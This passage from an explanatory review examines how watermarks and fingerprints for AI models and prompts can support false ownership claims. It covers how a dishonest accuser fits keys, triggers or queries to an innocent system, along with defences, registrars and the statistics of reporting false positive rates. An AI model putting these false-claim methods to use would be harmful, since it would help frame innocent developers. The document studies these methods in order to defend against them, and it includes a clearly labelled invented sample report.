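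With a threshold halfway between the scores of unrelated models and copies, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes tested. Liu and colleagues write that the claims also exceeded the strictest threshold, the lowest score of any copy, for every scheme but one. However, in one of their tests on small photographs, the claim against another scheme, DAWN, also fell short, scoring 69% when 76% was required.

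The accuser needed training data similar to the suspect's, so models trained on rare or private data may be harder to target. Innocent developers can also train their models to resist altered images, but this is only partly effective and makes training take 3 to 30 times as long. In one test, it lowered the false claim's score from 94% to 33%, still above the Adi scheme's halfway threshold of 29%, and reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

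### Evidence fitted to a known system

In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested claims against a model that the accuser can inspect. Their watermark is for spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The owner's key contains a secret input (the trigger) and a list of expected bits. Each internal bit records whether a chosen neuron is above or below its firing threshold at a given moment. Optional output bits record which of two tokens the model prefers.

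Keys chosen honestly almost never match by accident. On a language model with 215 million parameters, a claim succeeds only if the key matches at least 51 of 64 internal bits. None of 30,000 random keys matched that many on any of 20 marked versions or the unmarked one, so the false positive rate per key is below 0.010% at 95% confidence.

Riaño and colleagues then played the dishonest accuser against a smaller model with no watermark. Here the joint score was the lower of the internal and output counts, and a claim needed at least 22 of 32:

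| What the accuser fitted to the model | Internal bits | Output bits | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest random key) | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| Trigger | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Neurons and expected bits | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Neurons, expected bits and trigger | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| All of these and the output token pairs | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Optimising the trigger alone left the claim below the threshold and didn't improve the output bits. Choosing the expected answers was far more effective. If the accuser first reads which tokens the model prefers and then registers those preferences as the secret pattern, every output bit matches. The very low error rate for random keys doesn't protect an innocent developer against a key made this way.

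The weak result for the trigger may not hold for larger language models. The network in this test has fewer than a million parameters. In PROMPRINT, a tuned query alone drew the expected token from models with billions of parameters.

### Fixing the answer in advance

Many model fingerprints only check whether the suspect responds like the owner's model to inputs that the owner selects. A dishonest owner can therefore select inputs so easy that every competent model responds the same way. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, tried this on three such methods with two image collections each. In three of the six tests, innocent models were closer to the accuser's model than real copies were on average. They propose a defence that restricts the accuser's choice of answer.

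In FIT-Print, the owner chooses a target pattern, by default a logo reduced to 256 black or white pixels. The owner then adjusts the test inputs until the model's responses reproduce the pattern, and registers the model, the inputs and the pattern with a third party. A suspect model counts as a copy if its responses get at most 80 of the 256 pixels wrong.

Both versions of the method recognised all 48 copies, including those trained further or taught a new task. Neither version produced a false positive in 144 tests on independent models, while five competing methods that also work without access to the suspect model's parameters had false positive rates between 4.0% and 39.6%. The 144 tests reuse the same 48 models, which all derive from four originals, so they are less varied than tests on 144 separate models would be.

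Shao and colleagues also tried to make false claims against their own method by preparing inputs on several unrelated models at once. The error rates of innocent models barely changed and stayed above the threshold. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that they have no proof that false claims must fail. Their calculation that an innocent model passes with a probability of at most one in a billion assumes random test inputs, so it does not cover inputs chosen by a dishonest accuser.

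Even with honest inputs, the bits may not behave like coin tosses. Under one version of the method, when the verifier saw only each model's top answer, innocent models got an average of 37% of the bits wrong instead of the expected 50%. None fell below the 31.6% threshold, but the margin was much smaller than the calculation implies.

The target must also be something the accuser could not have copied from other models' responses, such as a recognisable logo. Shao and colleagues got equally good results with random noise as the target, but a registrar could hardly tell a noise pattern chosen honestly from one fitted to existing models, as in the MeMark test. The only evidence for text is a small case study of two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The protected models reproduced the target, but the study reports no tests on innocent models.

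### The same problem in soft prompts

A soft prompt is a learned list of numbers that adapts a model to a task, in place of written instructions. In *SWAP*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied soft prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They found that marks based on wrong labels are as easy to fake for soft prompts as for ordinary image classifiers. Even without a dishonest owner, three fingerprinting methods each mistook one prompt for a copy of another when the two had learned from separate samples of the same image collection.

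SWAP's mark is a secret order of four extra classes, which have names such as "Target 1". The owner trains the prompt so that CLIP ranks the classes in this order for every image, without changing its main answer. Four classes have 24 possible orders, so an unmarked prompt should produce the secret order for about 4.2% of images. The measured rates were between 1.4% and 7.1%.

False claims with altered images raised the share of correct rankings to between 4.4% and 16.4%. Even the highest figure would not have led to an accusation. The verifier measures how far each ranking is from the secret order, and any wrong ranking has a distance of at least 2. If 16.4% of the rankings are right, the average distance is at least 1.67, while an accusation requires an average clearly below 0.5.

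In a harder test, the accuser prepared images on two other soft prompts. The images produced the secret order in 89% to 98% of cases on those prompts, but in 4.6% to 7.2% on a third, innocent prompt. These attacks altered the images, so they do not cover an accuser who looks for class names that most CLIP prompts already rank in the same order. That approach would be closer to the successful claims against MeMark.

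### What a PromptCOS verifier has to show

PromptCOS lets the owner choose both the query and the mark. Yang and colleagues' threat model includes a thief and an owner trying to detect the theft, but not an owner who cheats. Since the optimiser adjusts the query and the mark together, a dishonest owner could use it to find a query that makes the model write the mark under almost any system prompt. Many innocent applications may run on that model, so the accuser would not need the evidence to transfer to other models.

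Honest optimisation has already come close to this result: without auxiliary tokens, unmarked prompts scored almost as high as marked ones.

Besides a high score from the suspect, the verifier must therefore show that the query does not produce the mark when the model has an empty system prompt or an unmarked one. This requirement is an inference from the design of PromptCOS and the false claims against other schemes, not the result of an experiment with a dishonest PromptCOS owner.

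Even if the query passes this check, the accuser may have fitted it to one application. Someone who obtained a competitor's system prompt could search for a query that produces an expected reply under that prompt and rarely under others, as PROMPRINT does for an honest owner. Tests on the bare model and on unmarked prompts would then show few false positives. Liu and colleagues make the same point about image models. Tests on other models cannot expose a false claim based on a query that works only on the suspected application, so the verifier needs proof that the query and mark are older than that application.

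### Dated commitments

An owner can commit to the evidence in advance without revealing it. The owner puts the evidence in a file and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An outside service records the hash and the date. In a dispute, the owner hands over the file, and the verifier checks that its hash matches the recorded one. In MeMark, the hash covers the key, the owner, the release and the exact model. The key includes at least 128 bits of randomness, so nobody can guess the contents and confirm the guess from the hash.

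For PromptCOS, the file should contain the marked prompt, the query, the mark, the scoring code, the threshold, the length cap and the number of attempts. The scoring code matters because the "World picker" reply scores from 0 to 0.85 depending on the rule, so an owner who could choose the rule after seeing the reply could also pick one that supports a false claim.

The accuser must at least have registered the evidence before the dispute, but that may not be early enough. An accuser who registered it after the suspect application launched could have studied the application first. An innocent developer also needs a dated record to prove whether the application or the evidence came first, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had one. The main limit of a commitment is that it doesn't show how the owner chose the evidence, so it cannot stop a claim prepared to work on many systems.

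### A trusted registrar

Besides recording dates, a registrar can run the query on unmarked systems before accepting a mark, or generate the secret evidence itself so that the owner cannot tailor it. If the registrar draws the mark at random after the query is fixed, the draw also bounds the rate of chance matches, though PromptCOS has trouble embedding such marks.

Liu and colleagues note that if the registrar generates a watermark's evidence, owners must use the registrar for every model they deploy, even though few will ever have a dispute. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that no institution suited to being the registrar exists yet, and suggest intellectual property offices or AI regulators. A registrar that stores the queries and marks would also be an attractive target, since a thief could use them to filter the marks out.

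Registration shows who registered a prompt first, not necessarily who wrote it. In both MeMark and SWAP, someone could add a second mark without erasing the original, and both claimants could then pass the technical test. These schemes favor the earlier registration, so a thief who registers a stolen prompt before its author does would benefit.

### Controls that the owner did not choose

An owner who knows the controls can prepare evidence that fails on them and works elsewhere, so someone else should choose them. Suppose a false claim works on a share f of innocent systems. The probability that n randomly chosen controls all miss it is

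(1 − f)^n

A verifier who runs five controls has a 97% chance of exposing a claim that works on half of all innocent systems. For a claim that works on a tenth of them, the verifier needs 29 controls to reach 95%. A claim fitted to a single application will almost certainly pass, however many controls the verifier runs.

Liu and colleagues propose that the judge train independent models for this check. Testing system prompts takes fewer resources, because the verifier can collect unmarked prompts and run them on an existing model. But an accuser who can submit claims repeatedly may learn how the controls respond and adjust the evidence to get past them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of disputes or making them more expensive. The verifier should also keep the control prompts secret and replace them regularly.

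### A limit on registered marks

A dishonest owner can also register thousands of unremarkable marks and wait for one to match an innocent system. Riaño and colleagues warn that commitments do not remove this risk, since each registered mark could later match by chance. The verifier has to count every mark the owner registered as a comparison, including those the owner never mentions in the dispute.

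A registrar can cap the number of marks per owner, but a dishonest owner may register under several names, and a company with hundreds of prompts may legitimately need hundreds of marks. A fee for each mark would discourage mass registration without banning it. The registrar could also record how many marks each owner holds and raise the threshold as that number grows. None of these measures would stop an accuser who needs only one carefully prepared mark.

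## Reporting the error rates

A published false positive rate of 0% can come from testing three innocent systems or thousands. Readers can tell which only if the verifier describes the test in enough detail. They can then work out how high the true rate might be and how much weight to give an accusation.

### What a reader needs to know

Anyone who publishes a false positive rate for a hidden mark should state:

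- the unit counted, which may be a reply, a query, a suspect or a whole batch of tests;
- the number of innocent systems, where they came from, and the number of runs on each;
- the threshold, whether a score has to reach it or exceed it, and the date on which the verifier fixed it;
- the scoring code, including its treatment of capitals, accents, spaces and short replies;
- the model version and decoding settings of the controls, and whatever the verifier knows about the suspect's;
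- the number of characters scored and the usual length of the replies;
- how many controls got each score, including the highest;
- the true positive rate at the same threshold and under the same procedure.

The unit comes first because summary figures are easy to misread. Yang and colleagues report an average watermark similarity of 99.3% for PromptCOS and a distinctiveness 60.8% above the best competing method, but neither figure is an error rate. The first is the average score of marked prompts, which would stay high even if a few stolen prompts went undetected. The second compares the gap between marked and unmarked scores for PromptCOS (0.74) with the same gap for the original PromptCARE (0.46).

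Analysts can calculate different error rates from the same data. Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018), in *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination*, compare calculations based on a 2014 Miami-Dade Police Department study of how often examiners wrongly match human fingerprints. The department reported false positives in about 3.0% of examinations, while another analysis put the rate at up to 1 in 18, or 5.6%. Such figures need not conflict, because an observed rate differs from an upper limit, and analysts can include or exclude inconclusive examinations. A verifier must similarly choose whether to count refusals. If 40 of 100 controls refuse to answer and two of the others match, the false positive rate is 2% among all controls but 3.3% among those that answered.

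A low false positive rate also means little without the true positive rate, since a verifier who never accuses anyone has no false positives. Hu and colleagues adapted IPGuard, a method designed for ordinary classifiers, to language models. The adapted method had a false positive rate of zero in all four of their tests, but it recognised no derived models. A variant of their own method, with one target word instead of a pair, recognised 98.9% of derived models but also wrongly matched 86.3% of unrelated ones.

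*CTCC* describes tests of how often marked models respond to the trigger at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.5 and with several values of top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the more probable tokens. To support a claim about false positives, a verifier would have to vary the same decoding settings on unmarked models.

False positives come from extreme controls, which averages and quartiles don't describe. For LLMPrint, Hu and colleagues report that the distance between the owner's model and unrelated models averages 0.857, with the middle half of the models between 0.817 and 0.933. These statistics don't include the smallest distance, which would show how close any unrelated model came to a match. Readers also need the exact scoring rule to interpret the distances. If the distance is the share of word preferences on which two models differ, unrelated models disagree with the owner's on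 86% of them on average, although coin tosses would give about 50%. Hu and colleagues have published their code, so readers can look up how the distance is calculated.

### Upper limits for small counts

If none of n controls matches, the observed false positive rate is zero, but the true rate could still be higher. With a true rate of p, the chance that n independent runs produce no match is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

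upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of n runs produces no false positives, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above this limit, a test with no false positives would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit is 1.5% for 200 runs and 0.06% for 5,000. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a verifier needs about 3,000 runs with no false positives.

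The 3/n approximation works well for about 20 runs or more. With only three runs, it gives a meaningless limit of 100%, while the exact formula gives 63%.

The limit rises quickly with the first few matches:

| False positives found | Approximate upper limit | With 100 controls | With 1,000 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.2% | 0.63% |
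| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.6% | 0.77% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.2% | 1.05% |

One LLMPrint test had a false positive rate of 1.2%, or two false matches among 166 unrelated quantised models. If the models were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 3.8%, roughly three times the published rate.

The formula that many people learn first, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are no matches, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Statistical software usually offers an exact binomial interval, often called Clopper-Pearson, which avoids this problem. The verifier should say whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for the upper end, so the upper limit with no matches is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for a one-sided interval.

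All these limits assume that the controls are a random sample of the systems the verifier might accuse.

### Counting systems instead of replies

Suppose a verifier samples 50 replies from each of 20 systems with unmarked prompts and finds no match. Treating the 1,000 replies as independent gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% on the share of replies that would falsely match. But the verifier has tested only 20 systems, so the upper limit on the share of unmarked systems that would match is 14%.

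To see why the first figure is misleading, suppose that one innocent application in ten always produces the mark and the others never do. A random sample of 20 applications has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of including none that produce it. In that case, the verifier would see 1,000 clean replies even though the true false positive rate was 10%. Another 1,000 replies from the same 20 applications would also be clean.

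The extra replies still have some value because they measure each system more accurately. If an application produces the mark in 6% of its replies, the mark will appear at least once in 50 replies about 95% of the time, but a single reply usually won't contain it.

When some controls match, the verifier can estimate the uncertainty with a version of the bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole systems, keeping all the replies from each system together. This doesn't work when no controls match, because every resample would also contain zero matches. The verifier also can't estimate how strongly the replies from one system depend on each other in that case, so it is safest to use the number of systems as the sample size.

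Systems can also form clusters. When Hu and colleagues tested two larger base models, they found no match among 693 models unrelated to those two, but all 693 derive from just five other base models. If the 693 were independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be 0.43%. If all versions of a base model behaved alike, there would be only five independent cases and the limit would be 45%. The appropriate figure lies between these, so the verifier should list the results for each base model separately. It also makes sense to group results for system prompts by developer or template.

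CTCC is an extreme case, with only three unmarked models. None of them gave the secret response, but with so few models the upper limit on the false positive rate is still 63%. A model has little reason to answer a contradiction with an arbitrary fixed phrase, so chance matches should be rare. That expectation is based on the method's design, though, and the three models add little evidence for it.

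Yang and colleagues print three unmarked replies, one each for question answering, mathematics and programming, and conclude that false positives "can hardly happen". Three replies without a false positive are too few to support this.

### What an accusation is worth

If most suspects are innocent, a verifier with a 1% false positive rate can be wrong in much more than 1% of its accusations. Suppose it tests 10,000 suspects, of which 100 use the protected prompt, and catches 99 of those. The 9,900 innocent suspects also produce 99 accusations, so half of all accusations are wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the innocent suspects produce about ten accusations, and about one accusation in eleven is wrong.

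In general, if b is the share of suspects that are guilty (the base rate), FPR the false positive rate and TPR the true positive rate, then

share of accusations that are wrong = (1 − b) × FPR / ((1 − b) × FPR + b × TPR)

After a clean set of controls, it is tempting to set the false positive rate to zero, which would make every accusation correct. The upper limit gives a more cautious answer. The following table again assumes that 1% of suspects are guilty and that the verifier catches 99% of them:

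| Innocent systems tested, none matching | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Share of accusations wrong at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 93% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6% |

The last column is not an estimate. A scheme with no false positives on 20 controls may be excellent, but that result alone does not rule out that most of its accusations are wrong.

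A positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. Hu and colleagues tested TRAP, a competing method that looks for a fixed string in the suspect's reply. On further-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and other models, TRAP had a true positive rate of 59.6% and a false positive rate of 50.0%. The ratio is 1.2, so a positive result raises a 1% chance of guilt to only 1.2%.

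In the same test, LLMPrint recognised 94.4% of the derived models and matched none of 373 unrelated ones. If the false positive rate is at its upper limit of 0.8%, a derived model is about 118 times as likely to match as an unrelated one, so a match would raise a 1% chance that a model is derived to 54%. This calculation treats the 373 models as independent, although they come from four base models.

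The base rate is rarely known, so a verifier can report the share of accusations that would be wrong at several base rates. The base rate may be very low when a platform scans its whole store, and much higher when an owner tests an application launched by a former employee who had access to the prompt. If half of such suspects were guilty, only 1% of accusations would be wrong with a 1% false positive rate and a 99% true positive rate. But if the owner picked the suspects because they resemble the protected application, the calculation should use the false positive rate measured on controls that also resemble it, instead of random ones.

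These calculations treat all scores above the threshold alike. But a suspect that returns the intact mark is more likely to be guilty than one that barely passes, so the report should give the score as well as the verdict. It is hard to say how much more likely, because n controls are too few to measure how often innocent systems get a perfect score if the rate is below about one in n.

### A model report

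The following report is for an imaginary PromptCOS verification. All its details and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and rule | One application, accused if the best of five replies scores at least 0.80 |
| Mark and scoring | 14 characters, position-wise score with the corrected formula, capitals kept, accents in NFC form |
| Length | First 1,000 characters of each reply; median reply 1,340 characters |
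| Dates | Query, mark, code and threshold fixed on 2 March; controls run on 9 March; suspect tested on 16 March |
| Decoding | Temperature 1.0 for all controls; unknown for the suspect |
| Random controls | 300 applications by 300 developers, 50 on each of six base models |
| Their best scores | 0.36 or less: 101; 0.43: 171; 0.50: 24; 0.57: 3; 0.64: 1 |
| False positives, random controls | 0 of 300, upper limit 1.0% |
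| False positives, hard controls | 1 of 40, upper limit 11%; the match came from a dictionary application |
| Refusals | 7 random controls refused every query and count as non-matches |
| True positives | 97 of 100 five-reply tests of the marked prompt, lower limit 92% |
| Suspect's scores | 1.00, 1.00, 0.43, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Other tests | 12 suspects tested in total, all with this one mark |

A reader can check the main claim and also answer questions the verifier did not consider. For instance, with a threshold of 0.50, 28 of the 300 random controls would have matched, a false positive rate of 9.3%. With a threshold of 0.60, one would have matched. If the suspect runs on one of the six base models, the most relevant controls are the 50 on that model, for which the upper limit on the false positive rate is 5.8%.

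The suspect returned the whole mark in four replies and no random control scored above 0.64, so its rank-based p-value is 1/301, or 0.3%. But 300 controls are too few to show that the false positive rate is below 1.0%. If the false positive rate were 1.0% and the base rate were 1%, about half of the accusations would be wrong. Testing 12 innocent suspects at that false positive rate would carry a risk of up to 12% of at least one false accusation.

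If the suspect is also a dictionary, the hard control's 11% limit is more relevant than the 1.0%, and the verifier should run more dictionaries before making an accusation. If the suspect is a tax adviser, the random controls are probably a better guide.

The true positive rate comes from repeated tests of one prompt on the owner's own model. This is reasonable for an unchanged copy, but it doesn't show how often the verifier would catch a thief who edited the prompt or used another model. Tests of those cases should have their own line in the report.

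Such a table takes less than a page. The verifier can publish the replies and code with it, or give them to a neutral expert if the mark must stay secret.

### What six studies disclose

The published studies differ in what they count, so their headline rates are not directly comparable. The table covers the main test of innocent systems in each:

| Scheme | What the main figure counts | Innocent cases | Rule for a match | Control scores reported | Detection under the same rule |
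|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptCOS | Average score per prompt | Number not stated | Threshold with no value given | Average, and smallest gap to a marked prompt | Average score only |
| PROMPRINT | Probability per query | 999 other prompts per query, on four models | Expected first token | Average, and highest for a typical query | Yes |
| CTCC | Share of dialogues | Three unmarked models, about 300 dialogues each, 100 of them with the trigger | Fixed secret response | No matches | Yes |
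| LLMPrint | Share of models | 161 to 415 models per test, from four base models | Mean of 13 controls plus 1.64 standard deviations | Mean, spread and quartiles | Yes |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | Error rate for a set of queries | 14 unmarked models | At least m of M responses | Probability of the secret response | Yes, as curves |
| Marks in peer reviews | Share of reviews, and any error in a batch | 10,022 and 28,028 reviews | Exact match with the drawn mark | Average number of listed marks per review | Yes, on 100 marked reviews |

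PromptCOS does not report the number of unmarked prompts or the threshold. With both, and the scores of the individual prompts, a reader could calculate a false positive rate and its upper limit. The paper also omits the decoding settings and reply lengths.

Lee and colleagues report probabilities instead of yes-or-no results. These are more informative than a few sampled replies because a reader can use them to calculate how often several queries would all match, under a stated assumption about their dependence. Their average of at most 2.2% is a rate per query, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1.5% that Hu and colleagues report for their worst test, which is a rate per model after 300 prompts with 100 replies each.

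Rao and colleagues give the most complete account. They state the number of innocent reviews, the rule and the detection rate under that rule, and they prove a limit on the false positive rate. Their test is also easier, since it only checks whether a review contains the drawn phrase.

If a limit on the false positive rate comes from a formula, the owner needs to report the values used to calculate it. The formula derived by Nasery and colleagues depends on M, the number of queries, m, the number of matches required, and k, the number of candidates from which the owner drew each response. With ten queries and three candidates, it gives a limit of 0.014% if all ten responses must match, 0.16% if nine must, and 1.3% if eight must. The number of queries alone is therefore not enough to calculate the limit. The owner also has to confirm that the draws were random and secret, because the formula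 assumes both.

Nasery and colleagues state the formula for "more than m" matches and then apply it with m equal to M, which would literally require more than ten matches out of ten. They clearly mean "at least m", and a report should word the rule that way.

### Which claims outsiders can check

Even with a detailed report, readers must rely on the verifier's honesty unless someone else can repeat the test. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) studied this problem for statistical text watermarks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output and make it detectable. Anthropic then announced its watermark for Claude, which led to a public dispute about what the watermark does.

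Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims by what it would take to settle them. Outsiders can test some with public tools. Others require the provider's cooperation, such as access to a detector that returns a score instead of a verdict. The rest need institutions that do not exist yet, like an accredited auditor who can inspect how a provider assigns its secret keys.

The only claim about Claude's deployed watermark that could be tested directly was Anthropic's statement that it adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and outside inspections support this. No provider has published how it calibrated its detector or how often the detector is wrong across its users. In 2024, OpenAI explained that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrongly flagged texts at scale.

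Nemecek and colleagues couldn't test the deployed systems, so they ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. They set the threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts would match, and adjusted it for each text length. At this false positive rate, the detector found 39% of marked prose texts of 200 tokens, and 56% to 59% of those with 400 tokens. On program code, it did little better than chance at any length.

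This way of reporting is useful because it gives both error rates at a stated threshold and separates the results by length and type of text. But each model supplied at most 1,000 unmarked prose texts, two for each prompt, so the 1% false positive rate is based on about ten wrongly flagged texts. The results also describe the method, not the deployed products, whose settings and thresholds are secret.

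For signal marks, anyone with an open-weight model can follow the PromptCOS procedure, make new marks and measure how often unmarked prompts match them. This gives a typical false positive rate for the method, but the rate for a particular owner's mark may be far higher or lower. To measure that rate, an outsider needs the owner's query, mark and scoring code.

Owners have a reason to withhold the query and mark, since a thief who knows them can filter them out. Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, a fingerprint becomes public after a single test. An owner with thousands of fingerprints can reveal the used ones along with the results and still have others to use. A PromptCOS owner has only one mark per prompt, so may prefer to let a neutral expert run the controls.

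The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published guidance on marking synthetic content and evaluating the marks, and Article 50(7) lets the European Commission make common rules binding if the voluntary code of practice proves inadequate. According to Nemecek and colleagues, neither has yet produced a protocol specific enough to run. About 190 organisations have signed the code of practice, which commits them to provide detection systems but does not specify a shared evaluation protocol or independent audits. Nemecek and colleagues call for providers to disclose how they calibrate their detectors, guarantee error rates at stated thresholds and report results by language and content type.

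They also want people to be able to dispute a result without relying on the provider alone. If a provider wrongly attributes someone's text to its model, that person can currently challenge the finding only through the provider's own detector. But if a developer is accused on the basis of a signal mark and the owner hands over the query, the mark and the scoring code, the developer can send the query to other unmarked applications and count how many match.
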